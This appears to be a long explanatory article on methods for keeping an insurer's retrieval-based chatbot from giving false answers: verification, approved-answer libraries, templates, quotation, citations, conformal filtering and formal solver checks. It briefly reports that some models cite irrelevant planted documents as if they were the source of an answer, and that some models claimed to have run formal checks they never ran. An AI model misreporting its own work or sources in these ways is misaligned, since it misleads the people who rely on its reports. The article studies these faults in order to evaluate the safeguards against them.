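*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks smaller units than claims. The method extracts the names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and looks for each one in the retrieved passages. It scores how closely the wording, the meaning and any numbers match, then repeats the comparison after small changes to the passages, in case the match was accidental. A model trained on these scores marks unsupported items.

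These models' average AUC across three sets of answers ranged from 80% to 88%. The method is well suited to catching an answer that gives Standard customers 60 days instead of 30. But a phrase gets the top score for wording if it occurs in the passage, as "full refund" does in P1. The method has only simple pattern rules for catching wrong relationships, so the Premium promise would probably pass.

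It could also block correct answers that involve a calculation. If a Standard customer bought the plan ten days ago, the chatbot might correctly reply that 20 days remain. No passage contains the number 20, so it would count against the answer.

### One source for everything about one thing

Requiring each claim to have a single supporting source does not help, because each half of the false promise already has one. The rule has to cover all the claims about the same thing together, as D-FActScore does for people. If everything the answer tells a Premium customer had to come from P2, the rule would block the false refund promise. But it would also block the correct answer that Standard customers can get a full refund within 30 days unless they have made a claim, since that needs both P1 and P3. Requiring a single document instead of a single passage would be too lenient, because the insurer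 may well describe both plans on one page.

In Zhu and colleagues' shopping test, a language model that saw only the evidence on the chosen product had an AUC of 71.9%, compared with 75.9% for one without this restriction, a difference that could be chance. The restricted model caught 92 of the 156 misattributed claims and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 118 correct ones. A small entailment model that took the chosen product into account reached an AUC of 82.9%, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the restriction.

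Zhu and colleagues' own detector reached 96.2%. It reads the agent's internal state just before the agent writes the doubtful detail, so it requires access to the model. They developed it with almost 1,000 labelled claims from the same shopping task. When they also used it to correct answers, 95% of sessions in one comparison had no misattributed claims, but only 63% of the correct claims were kept. The 95% may be too high, because they judged the corrected answers with the same detection method and some manual checks.

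For a small collection, the insurer could label each passage with the plans it applies to. P1 would be labeled Standard, P2 Premium, and P3 both. The checker would then compare statements about Premium only with P2 and P3, which would block the false statement about a refund and still allow the one about the exclusion for claims. Someone would have to keep the labels correct, and the checker would have to identify which plan each statement is about. The checker would still pass "You can cancel at any time" as a reply to a Premium customer who had asked about money.

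## Limiting the chatbot to quotations, templates and pre-approved answers

An organisation can limit the chatbot to certain answers instead of inspecting what the model has already written. The strictest design sends only complete answers that somebody has approved. Looser designs fill gaps in approved sentences, copy passages word for word, or attach citations to free text. An organisation can also have staff approve each reply before it is sent. None of these designs ensures that an answer fits the customer's question.

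### A library of approved answers

The insurer could write answers to its 300 most common questions and have reviewers approve each one. When a customer asks a question, a classifier scores how well each stored answer fits. The software sends the best match, or passes the question to staff if no score is high enough. Reviewers can read 300 answers in a few days, but they could not read everything a model might write.

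A language model can also choose the answer. In the simplest method, the model returns an answer's number and the software looks up the text. Software can also restrict what the model writes by setting a forbidden token's score to minus infinity before converting the scores into probabilities. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the model cannot produce that token. Developers use such restrictions to impose required words, patterns, grammars or a fixed list of permitted outputs, according to *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025).

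A library guarantees that customers see only wording that reviewers have approved, but that wording may be wrong for a particular customer. Suppose one stored answer reads, "You can cancel within 30 days of purchase for a full refund, unless you have made a claim." The insurer wrote this for Standard customers, and it is correct and complete for them. A Premium customer who asks about getting money back uses almost the same words, so the classifier may well choose this answer. The customer then gets a refund promise that no document makes for Premium. Starting the answer with "On the Standard plan" would help the customer notice the mistake, and looking up the customer's plan before choosing an answer would usually prevent it.

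Restricting a model to a list of answers can also hide the fact that none of them fits the question. Suppose neither answer A nor answer B fits, and a model writing freely would give A a probability of 0.001 and B 0.0005. If the software allows only A and B and rescales their probabilities, A rises to 0.001/0.0015, or about 67%. The list therefore needs an entry for "none of these", and the insurer should test it with questions the library does not cover.

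### Templates with checked slots

A template is an approved sentence with gaps, such as "[Plan] customers may cancel [period]. [Refund rule]." Software fills each gap, or slot, and checks the value against a list or a pattern. Unlike a stored answer, a template can include details specific to the customer. For example, the software can calculate from the purchase date that a Standard customer has 20 days left to cancel.

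Checking each slot separately does not prevent wrong combinations of approved values. Suppose the template allows two plans, two periods ("within 30 days of purchase" and "at any time") and two refund rules ("You will get a full refund unless you have made a claim" and "Please ask us about refunds"). It can then produce eight answers (2 × 2 × 2), of which only two match the insurer's passages. In one of the other six, Premium customers can cancel at any time and get a full refund. That answer passes because each value is on its list. To prevent this, the insurer can keep a table with one row per plan and fill the whole template from a single row. The answer will then be right for that plan if the row is right, though the software can still pick the wrong plan or template.

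These guarantees don't hold if a language model writes the template. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records. A model selects relevant sentences from the record and writes a template for the question, and the software inserts the selected sentences word for word. In one example, the template introduces a list of reasons for an emergency operation on a ruptured aorta. One listed sentence describes how well the patient's wound was healing, which can't be a reason for the operation. The answer therefore gives a false explanation, even though the sentence is in the record.

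Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that model-written templates can introduce errors and recommend human review wherever such a system is used. The competition they entered limited answers to 75 words, so the system often had to summarise the filled template, and those summaries were no longer sets of exact quotations.

### Copying from the sources

A quote-only chatbot shows the customer only passages from the documents. The safest way to build one is to have the model point to a passage and let ordinary software copy it. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes Matt Yeung's version of this, Deterministic Quoting, in which the model cannot alter the quoted text.

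Models make mistakes when they write out quotations themselves. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to find particular clauses in contracts and reproduce them exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model they tested, succeeded 56% of the time. Some failures may come from choosing the wrong clause or from formatting, since the clauses had to appear in a structured data format. In this and other copying tasks, models changed a word or character in the middle of a quotation, stopped too early or ran on too long. One model, asked for a complete laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence. A chatbot that cut short a quotation from an insurance policy in this way could leave out an exception.

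Training on the task raised the average share of contract clauses that three small models copied exactly from 14% to 95%. But an insurer can avoid copying errors altogether by having software, rather than a model, do the copying.

Another approach restricts the model so that it can write only what the sources contain. Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, present a system that searches a collection by writing quotations from it. At each step, an index lists the tokens that can follow the words written so far, and the software gives all other tokens zero probability. Because an early choice can lead to a dead end, the system keeps several candidate quotations open at once. Every finished quotation is therefore a continuous stretch of text from the collection. (One of the collections they used consisted of short statements that another model had rewritten from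 Wikipedia, so an exact quotation from it was not necessarily Wikipedia's wording.)

A looser rule forbids only short word sequences that are absent from the sources. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) uses a rule of this type to select text before a model writes sentences from it. On the insurer's passages, a rule that checked sequences of five words would allow this sentence:

"Premium plan customers may cancel within 30 days of purchase for a full refund."

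P1 and P2 both contain "plan customers may cancel", so the model can start in P2 and continue in P1. Every run of five words in the sentence occurs in one passage or the other. The shortest run that occurs in neither has six words, "Premium plan customers may cancel within".

Jain and colleagues' system would block that sentence because it does not appear as continuous text in any source. But a rule that only requires continuous text would still allow "customers may cancel within 30 days of purchase for a full refund", which is P1 without its first two words. Quoting whole sentences is therefore safer than quoting fragments.

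A chatbot can also quote its sources exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues' system alternates between quoting and writing freely. When they asked it who had a baby at 100 in the Bible, it quoted one statement that Sarah was 90 when Isaac was born and another that Abraham was 100, but then answered "Sarah and Abraham".

### How exact quotations mislead

Quoting P1 in full without P3 misleads a Standard customer who has made a claim, although every word is approved.

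In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often copied text goes wrong. They had 16 systems summarise each of 100 news articles using only sentences or parts of sentences from the article. Two annotators examined the 1,600 summaries and found at least one of five types of problem in 484 of them, or 30.3%.

| Problem | Share of summaries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
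| Incorrect reference | 3.9% | A word such as "that" or "they" refers to something different than in the article |
| Incomplete reference | 15.4% | It is unclear what such a word refers to |
| Incorrect connection | 1.1% | A sentence or fragment appears to belong with text it has nothing to do with |
| Incomplete connection | 10.7% | A sentence starting with "But", for example, appears without the point it responds to |
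| Other misleading content | 4.9% | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way |

One article reported that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top but leave their rubbish behind, and that an Indian army team therefore planned to collect some of it. One system copied the sentence about failing to reach the top, skipped the part about rubbish, and continued with the sentence that begins "That's why", so the army seemed to be going because so many climbers fail. Another system joined fragments so that more than 200 climbers who had died trying to climb the mountain seemed to have died cleaning up the rubbish.

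Most of the problems were less serious than these. Only the incorrect references and connections made a summary state something the article did not support, and they affected at most 81 summaries, about 5%. Freely written summaries were probably unfaithful more often. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite two earlier studies that found about 30% and 42% of them unfaithful on the same news collection, though the studies defined errors differently.

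The system that always copied an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, presumably because consecutive sentences keep their context. Four of the five automatic checks that the researchers tried had little or no correlation with the annotators' judgments.

The 30.3% figure comes from 16 systems from 2022 or earlier that summarised news rather than answering questions, so it is not an error rate for today's chatbots. A current language model might choose sentences better.

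In a newer study, *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a quote-only system for research papers on language technology and tested how well models choose quotations to answer a question. They took 20 computer-generated queries with five retrieved passages each, marked 47 of the 100 passages as relevant, and highlighted the words that helped to answer the query. The best model was a small one trained for the task. The researchers had highlighted 65% of the words it selected, but it found only 45% of all the words they had highlighted.

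Asking a model to select more text brought in more irrelevant material. A Mistral model given this instruction found 73% of the words highlighted as relevant, but only 34% of what it selected was relevant. These figures could easily change, because the test was small and the researchers did the highlighting themselves. Recski and colleagues describe their approach as hallucination-free, which is correct if a hallucination is something the sources do not support, but an answer that leaves out relevant text can still mislead a customer.

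Linking P3 to P1 in the collection would prevent that particular omission, if the software always quoted the two together.

### Free text with citations

Citations restrict an answer much less than quotations do, because the model still writes its own sentences. The cited text may not exist, it may not support the sentence, or the model may not have used it to write the answer.

Software can determine whether quoted text exists in a source document. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of the Claude models that does this. The developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences or keeps blocks that the developer has defined. The model marks which sentences or blocks support each part of its answer, and software converts the marks into quoted text and a location in the document. Because the quoted text comes directly from the document, Anthropic guaranteed in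 an earlier version of its documentation that citations contain valid pointers to the documents provided. The feature does not ensure that every part of an answer has a citation. In the current documentation, Anthropic advises developers who use the feature to extract particular facts to check that each fact has a value and at least one citation, since neither is guaranteed.

A sentence can be false even when its pointers are valid. The chatbot could write "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund", with a pointer to P2 for the cancellation and one to P1 for the refund, and both pointers would lead to approved text.

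A groundedness checker or a human reader must judge whether the text supports the sentence, and support does not guarantee truth. GopherCite, an early DeepMind system, answered questions and quoted text from the web as evidence. In *GopherCite*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report that paid participants found its answers correct and well supported for about 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions asking for an explanation. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The participants judged this answer plausible and supported, but not true.

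*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model uses the text it cites. A model might answer from memory and then look for a document that contains the same words, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation may be correct, but it is misleading about where the answer came from.

Their experiment used Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG, and questions that people had typed into a search engine. In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about a 1974 speech by President Nixon, put that text among the documents, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon text.

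The model cited such unrelated documents in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% when the researchers added the phrase to a document that the model had identified as relevant but had not cited, and 55% when they added it to one that the model had cited for something else. These figures cover only cases where the model repeated its original statement.

The 57% comes from a single model and applies to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a false citation, so it is not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The result for relevant documents is also harder to interpret than the one for the Nixon text. If a document about *Rocky* ends with the name of one of the film's actors, a reader might reasonably treat that as some evidence for the answer. Wallat and colleagues checked for this by giving the model only the altered document, and it reproduced the statement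 in 14% to 21% of cases. But it did so in only 30% to 43% of cases with documents it had originally cited, so the check is not very sensitive. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show how often that happens with ordinary documents.

Whether P1 supports the answer usually matters more to a customer than whether the model relied on it. The insurer has reason to care about both, because a model that gives the 30-day limit from memory and cites P1 only because the words match may keep answering "30 days" after the insurer changes P1 to 14 days. The insurer can test for this by changing the number in a trial copy of P1 and asking the question again.

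### Approval by staff before sending

The model can also draft an answer for an employee to read, correct and send. A person then approves the exact wording before the customer sees it. Unlike a library of pre-approved answers, the model can still combine passages and adapt the answer to the customer.

This guarantees only that somebody approved the reply, not that it is right. An employee who compares a draft based on P1 with P1 itself will find that they agree. To notice the missing exception, the employee has to know about P3 or search for it. Reading fluent, mostly correct drafts all day also makes it tempting to approve them quickly. Recski and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, and add that users often skip the tedious work of checking.

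Suppose the insurer's chatbot drafts 10,000 answers, of which 5% are faulty, and staff spend two minutes checking each answer. The work takes about 333 hours. If staff catch four out of five faulty drafts, 100 false answers still reach customers, roughly as many as the Leiden detector would miss. Staff could catch more if they also saw the customer's plan, any claims and the exceptions to the rule. They could also add good replies to the library so that nobody has to approve the same answer again.

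### What the restrictions cost

All these designs leave more questions unanswered or make customers wait. Even GOV.UK Chat, which writes freely, leaves 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered. A library of pre-approved answers covers only the questions somebody expected customers to ask. However, Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite's answers were much better when it could decline some questions.

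The answers also become less tailored to the customer. Someone who bought the Standard plan ten days ago and wants to know how many days are left has to work it out from a quotation of P1. Someone who asks in everyday words may get a clause written for lawyers. A customer with two questions may get a complete answer to only one.

The library of pre-approved answers gives the strictest control but takes the most work to maintain. If the refund period changes from 30 days to 14, someone has to edit one passage for a quote-only chatbot, or one table row for a template that takes its values from a table. In the library, someone has to find every answer that depends on the old period, including one worded "you have about a month to decide", which a search for "30" would miss. The work multiplies if the insurer offers each answer in several languages. Recording which passages each stored answer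 depends on would at least show reviewers what to check.

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on what a wrong answer would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a free answer is wrong, *L* the loss it would cause, and *h* the cost of passing the question to staff. If staff always answer correctly, free text is cheaper on average only when

*p* × *L* < *h*.

If a false refund promise costs £400 and a staff reply costs £5, the chatbot should write its own answers about refunds only if it is wrong less than 1.25% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, errors add an average of £8 to each answer, which is more than the staff reply costs. If the customer is asking where to find a form and a wrong answer costs £20, the same error rate adds only 40p, so letting the chatbot write the answer is better. The cost of a wrong answer should include what the customer loses as well as what the insurer has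 to pay.

This favours strict designs for refunds, exclusions, deadlines and eligibility. A customer may give up cover or miss a deadline because of one wrong sentence, and often can't tell that it is wrong. Such rules are also relatively few, so the insurer can feasibly write and maintain approved answers about them.

Free text is better for explaining a term, finding the right document or describing how to fill in a form. People word these questions in too many ways for a library of pre-approved answers to cover, and they often notice a wrong answer as soon as they try to follow it. Refusing to answer can also cause harm, because a customer who gets no reply may guess or ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the insurer's documents.

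The insurer can combine the library and the model by sending questions about money to the library and letting the model answer the rest. But this relies on another classifier to sort the questions, and the model can still bring up money when answering a question about something else. A Premium customer might ask only how to cancel, and the model might explain the procedure correctly and then add that a full refund will follow. The insurer would have to check the drafts as well as the questions, and replace any statement about refunds with the approved answer for that customer's plan.

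## What statistical and formal guarantees cover

An insurer that lets its chatbot write some answers freely can get three kinds of guarantee about them. Tests can establish an upper limit on the error rate. Conformal methods remove doubtful claims so that a chosen share of answers should contain no errors. Formal rules let software prove that an answer follows from the insurer's policy. Even when all three guarantees hold, a Premium customer can still receive a false promise of a refund.

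### A clean run of tests

Suppose the insurer puts 300 questions to the chatbot and reviewers find no false answers. If the tests are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A chatbot with a higher error rate would have more than a 95% chance of giving at least one false answer in 300, so the insurer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

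For *n* tests, the limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes 3,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to 0.1% and 30,000 to reach 0.01%. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, 300 clean tests are still compatible with almost 1,000 false ones.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. If the insurer fixes the fault and reruns the same 300 questions, a clean result would be weak evidence, because the developers now know which question to get right. They need new questions after a fix and after any change to the model, the prompt or the documents.

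The limit applies only to questions like the ones in the test. If 30 of 3,000 test questions come from Premium customers who have made a claim, the limit for that group is 10%, not 0.1%. Similarly, asking 30 questions a hundred times each shows whether the chatbot repeats its answers, but reveals little more about how it handles other questions than asking each one once.

If reviewers notice only 80% of false answers, the limit rises to about 3.75/*n*, assuming they miss errors at random. But if they check each half of the false refund promise against the documents separately and approve both, no number of tests will reveal the error.

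### Dropping doubtful claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold, so that errors stay below a chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to text. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect *n* calibration questions, have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
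2. Give every claim a confidence score. The best of their practical scoring methods had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
3. Have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. For each question, find the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim. This is the question's calibration score.
5. Sort the calibration scores and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the share of faulty answers the operator will tolerate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
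6. In each new answer, delete the claims whose confidence is below that threshold, and write the rest up as the reply.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.8, the software deletes every claim with a confidence below 0.8.

The proof uses the new question's calibration score, which nobody can see without labelling the answer. If the new question and the 99 old ones come from the same source in random order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. In 90 of those ranks, it is no higher than the threshold, so the threshold removes every unsupported claim from the new answer. The filtered answer is therefore correct with a probability of at least 90%. The proof holds however good or bad the confidence scores are, but poor scores make the method delete more claims.

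Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 questions from each of three datasets and did the labelling themselves. For biographies, the hardest task, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of GPT-4's answers without an error from 25–30% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

Conformal filtering can always meet its guarantee by deleting every claim, since an empty answer contains no false ones. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman, 2026) tested the method on systems in which the model decides when to search again. With both GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, answers were better supported under stricter targets, but they kept fewer claims and were more often empty.

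### What the 90% refers to

The promised percentage is the share of answers that contain no false claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a 90% target does not mean that 90% of the claims in each answer are true. One false claim among ten makes the whole answer faulty. With a 95% target (α = 0.05), 100,000 answers may include 5,000 faulty ones, and the method doesn't identify which.

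The guarantee also covers only the average over all customers. Suppose that 10% of the insurer's questions come from Premium customers, and that filtering leaves 2% of the answers to Standard customers and 32% of those to Premium customers faulty. The average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, so the guarantee holds, although almost a third of the answers to Premium customers are faulty. If an advertising campaign then raises the Premium share to 40%, the average becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 14%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the questions no longer resemble the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that filtering is fragile in practice when the questions change and when the retrieved text contains distracting material.

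The true rate also depends on which questions happen to be chosen for calibration. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, it typically differs from the target by about 3 percentage points. More questions narrow this gap. Very strict targets also require more questions, since 99 questions allow a guarantee of at most 99%, and a guarantee of 99.9% takes at least 999.

The most important limitation for the insurer is in the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto label claims one at a time and assume that the merged text is correct exactly when every claim in it is. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that they treat support for each claim as enough for the whole output. If the splitter drops "Premium" from the refund half of the false promise, the labellers may accept both halves. The false promise then counts as a correct answer during calibration, and the method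 can meet its 90% target even if many of the "correct" answers are such promises. GPT-4 could also join claims wrongly in the last step, when it writes the remaining ones up as new text.

The main theorem does not need this assumption. It requires only a label for the complete text that remains at each threshold. An answer with eight claims can shrink in at most eight steps, so labellers would have to read up to eight texts per calibration question, or 792 for 99 questions. They would mark as errors both the false refund promise and an answer about the Standard refund that was correct until deletion removed its exception for claims. This labelling would take a few days, and without it the guarantee does not cover recombination errors.

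### Proving an answer from rules

The insurer can also write its policy as logical rules and have software check each answer against them:

- **R1:** Standard ∧ days ≤ 30 ∧ ¬claim → refund
- **R2:** Premium → cancel
- **R3:** claim → ¬refund

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". R1 means that if a customer on the Standard plan cancels within 30 days of purchase and has made no claim, then they get a full refund. R2 lets Premium customers cancel at any time, and R3 rules out refunds after a claim.

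A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that there are none. To test an answer, the software uses the solver to look for a case in which the rules and the known facts about the customer hold but the answer is false. If no such case exists, the answer follows from the rules and those facts.

The solver finds a counterexample to "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund", because under R3 a Premium customer who has made a claim gets no refund. A guardrail that passes only proved answers would block this one.

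But the solver can also find a case in which the promise is true, because the rules do not cover refunds for Premium customers without a claim. It therefore does not prove that the promise is false for every Premium customer. The table shows this and four other checks.

| Known facts | Answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | "You may cancel at any time" | Proved | R2 |
| Premium | "You will get a full refund" | Undecided | R3 forbids it after a claim, and no rule covers other cases |
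| Premium, has made a claim | "You will get a full refund" | Refuted | R3 |
| Standard, bought ten days ago, no claim | "You will get a full refund" | Proved | R1 |
| Standard, bought ten days ago | "You will get a full refund" | Undecided | It depends on whether the customer has made a claim |

The last row shows the solver's main advantage over a groundedness checker. If the search misses P3, the groundedness checker checks the answer against only P1 and accepts it. The solver uses the whole set of rules every time, so it finds the case of a customer who has made a claim. The chatbot can then ask about claims before it promises anything.

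To refute the false Premium promise outright, the insurer would have to add a rule that nobody gets a refund except under R1. None of the three passages contains that rule, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether it is true.

### The step between prose and logic

The solver's result depends on how accurately the prose was translated into rules. Even writing R1 required a decision, because P1 does not mention claims. A literal translation, "Standard ∧ days ≤ 30 → refund", contradicts R3 for any Standard customer who makes a claim in the first 30 days. A human reader takes P3 as an exception to P1, but the solver would derive that no such customer can exist.

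Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airline chatbot that could wrongly tell customer service staff that a customer is eligible for a refund. Language models translate the airline's refund policy into rules, which experts can inspect and test. When the chatbot answers a question, several models separately translate the exchange into facts and claims, and a solver compares these with the rules. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all the translations agree.

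A solver can catch a wrong answer that language models miss. In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season and offers a senior discount, with extra rules about fees, credits and tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds that buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total to $35.34, so the senior has enough. Two Claude models, asked to judge the chatbot's answer, wrongly approved it.

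AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised customers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow their business rules. AWS's more careful documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, describes the solver's step as sound but warns that the translation into formal logic uses language models and may contain errors. Agreement between several models reduces this risk, but not if they all misread a sentence in the same way.

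A verdict of "valid" also covers only the parts of an answer that the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service might find this valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The insurer's rules have no variable for payment times, so the service could find "You will get a full refund within ten working days" valid for an eligible Standard customer even if the model invented the ten days. The service lists the parts it could not translate, but the insurer's software has to check that list.

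The service returns a verdict but doesn't block answers, so the software that calls it must act on the verdict. For an undecided answer, AWS suggests adding the missing conditions, asking the user about them, or sending the answer with a warning that it may be incomplete. If the insurer chose the warning, the false refund promise would still reach the customer.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), another version of the 2025 paper, reports a "soundness" of 99.4% on a set of policy questions. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. It does not measure how often an approved answer is right. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, so 94.4% of approved answers were right.

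The service's formal check approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 15%. When three language models judged the answers and all three had to agree, they correctly approved 366 and wrongly approved 30. The formal check made a third as many wrong approvals but approved fewer than half as many valid answers. The insurer would have to rewrite most of the valid answers that failed, or send those questions to staff.

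Translation is harder still for contracts. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on turning clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic. A solver then determined whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The results matched the human labels in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 48%.

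Some of this difficulty comes from the law itself. One clause lets a recipient use confidential information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. A lawyer might infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but that follows only if the agreement states that purpose. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from "follows" to "neither" for reasons like this.

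The solver did make the models more cautious. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated an unsupported statement as following from the clause in 20.3% of all examples. With the solver, it did so in 3.9%, and the rate also fell for the other four models. But all five models sometimes reported the result of a formal check without carrying it out, so an insurer should check that the solver actually runs.

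In *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, a review of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) make the same point about proofs in general. A solver's guarantee applies to the formula it receives, not to the sentence a person wrote. If the sentence is translated into the wrong formula, the system issues what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate because people are less likely to question a proof than an ordinary prediction.

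### Figures from company accounts

Formal checks work best where the facts are in a form software can read. US companies file their accounts with machine-readable tags that identify each figure, its period and its unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check numerical answers. For a question about Apple's operating expenses in the 2025 financial year, it takes the two components from the filing, $34,550 million and $27,601 million, and obtains the formula without using the model's answer. A solver accepts the answer only if it matches the sum, $62,151 million, to within half a unit of the last reported digit. If VeriFin can't establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

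Kekatos and colleagues tested VeriFin on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 600 questions. Of those answers, 92 were wrong. VeriFin accepted none of the 92, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. The paper reports this result as none of 600 incorrect claims, but 600 was the number of questions. By the rule of three, the rate at which VeriFin accepts wrong answers is below about 3.3%, with 95% confidence. With 600 wrong answers, the limit would have been 0.5%.

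The result is weaker for more capable models. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three, but three cases provide almost no evidence about how it treats wrong answers. It also rejected 37 correct answers, so 37 of its 40 rejections were false alarms. In some of the false rejections that Hall and colleagues examined, VeriFin had misinterpreted the question, for example by comparing a correct 2025 figure with 2026 data.

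The 600 questions also suited the method, because Hall and colleagues built them from calculations declared in the filings, where VeriFin also looks up its formulas. On two outside datasets, VeriFin still accepted no wrong answers, but it abstained on about 20% to 30% of GPT-5.5's answers. These results are strong evidence that formal checking can stop wrong sums, but much weaker evidence that it works on prose such as the insurer's policy, which has no tags. Even for accounts, *FinVerify* (2026) warns that a claim accepted by the related checker it describes is not an audit opinion, and that checker sends every flag to a human reviewer.

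Kekatos and colleagues found no method that combines guarantees about separate components into one about the whole system. Adding up the components' failure rates only limits how often any of them fails. If search, translation and writing each fail at most 5% of the time, at most 15% of answers involve a failure at any stage. But an answer can still be bad when all three stages succeed, so more than 15% of answers may be bad.

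### Proved answers that still mislead

An answer can follow logically from true rules and still give a customer a false idea. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example. If tariffs for France will go up 10%, it follows that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries, because an "or" statement is true whenever one part is. But readers will conclude that tariffs for other countries might go up, which the original statement doesn't support.

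The insurer's rules allow the same mistake. R2 proves the sentence "Premium customers may cancel at any time or get a full refund" because its first half is true. Most customers would read it as an offer of two options, but the solver would approve it for every Premium customer, including those who have made a claim.

"If" causes a similar problem. When people are told that tariffs will rise if interest rates do not fall, many infer that tariffs will not rise if rates do fall. A chatbot could tell a Standard customer, "If you cancel within ten days, you will get a full refund, provided you have made no claim." This follows from R1, but a customer on day 20 may think it is too late to get a full refund.

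Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from an answer, and then checking those inferences too. For the "or" sentence, the list should include "Premium customers can get a full refund", which would fail the check. The approach depends on the model listing the right inferences, and they acknowledge that it may invent irrelevant ones. They reject showing users the formal proof instead, because few people would read it or notice what was misleading. They support their proposal with examples and research on human reasoning, but do not test it.

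In general, a check that judges outputs one at a time cannot limit what several of them convey together.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Two well-known mathematical results seem to show that the insurer can't succeed. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's 2024 paper *Hallucination Is Inevitable* represents truth as a function that gives one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from the function's on any input.

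The proof lists the models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and lists all possible questions the same way. It then constructs a truth function whose answer to the first question differs from M₁'s, whose answer to the second differs from M₁'s and M₂'s, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on infinitely many questions.

The theorem shows that no model can be right about every conceivable truth. But the correct answers in its construction depend on the models' own outputs, and an insurer's refund rules do not change to contradict its chatbot. The theorem also gives no error rate, since a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that are still a tiny fraction of all possible questions. "I don't know" also counts as an error whenever the truth function has a different output, so a chatbot that abstained on every question would hallucinate by this definition without ever making a false claim.

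Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a minimum rate of false statements, based on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The later argument about birthdays by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues uses the same share. The 2023 result assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it produces each statement about as often as its probability warrants. The less calibrated the model is, the lower this minimum becomes.

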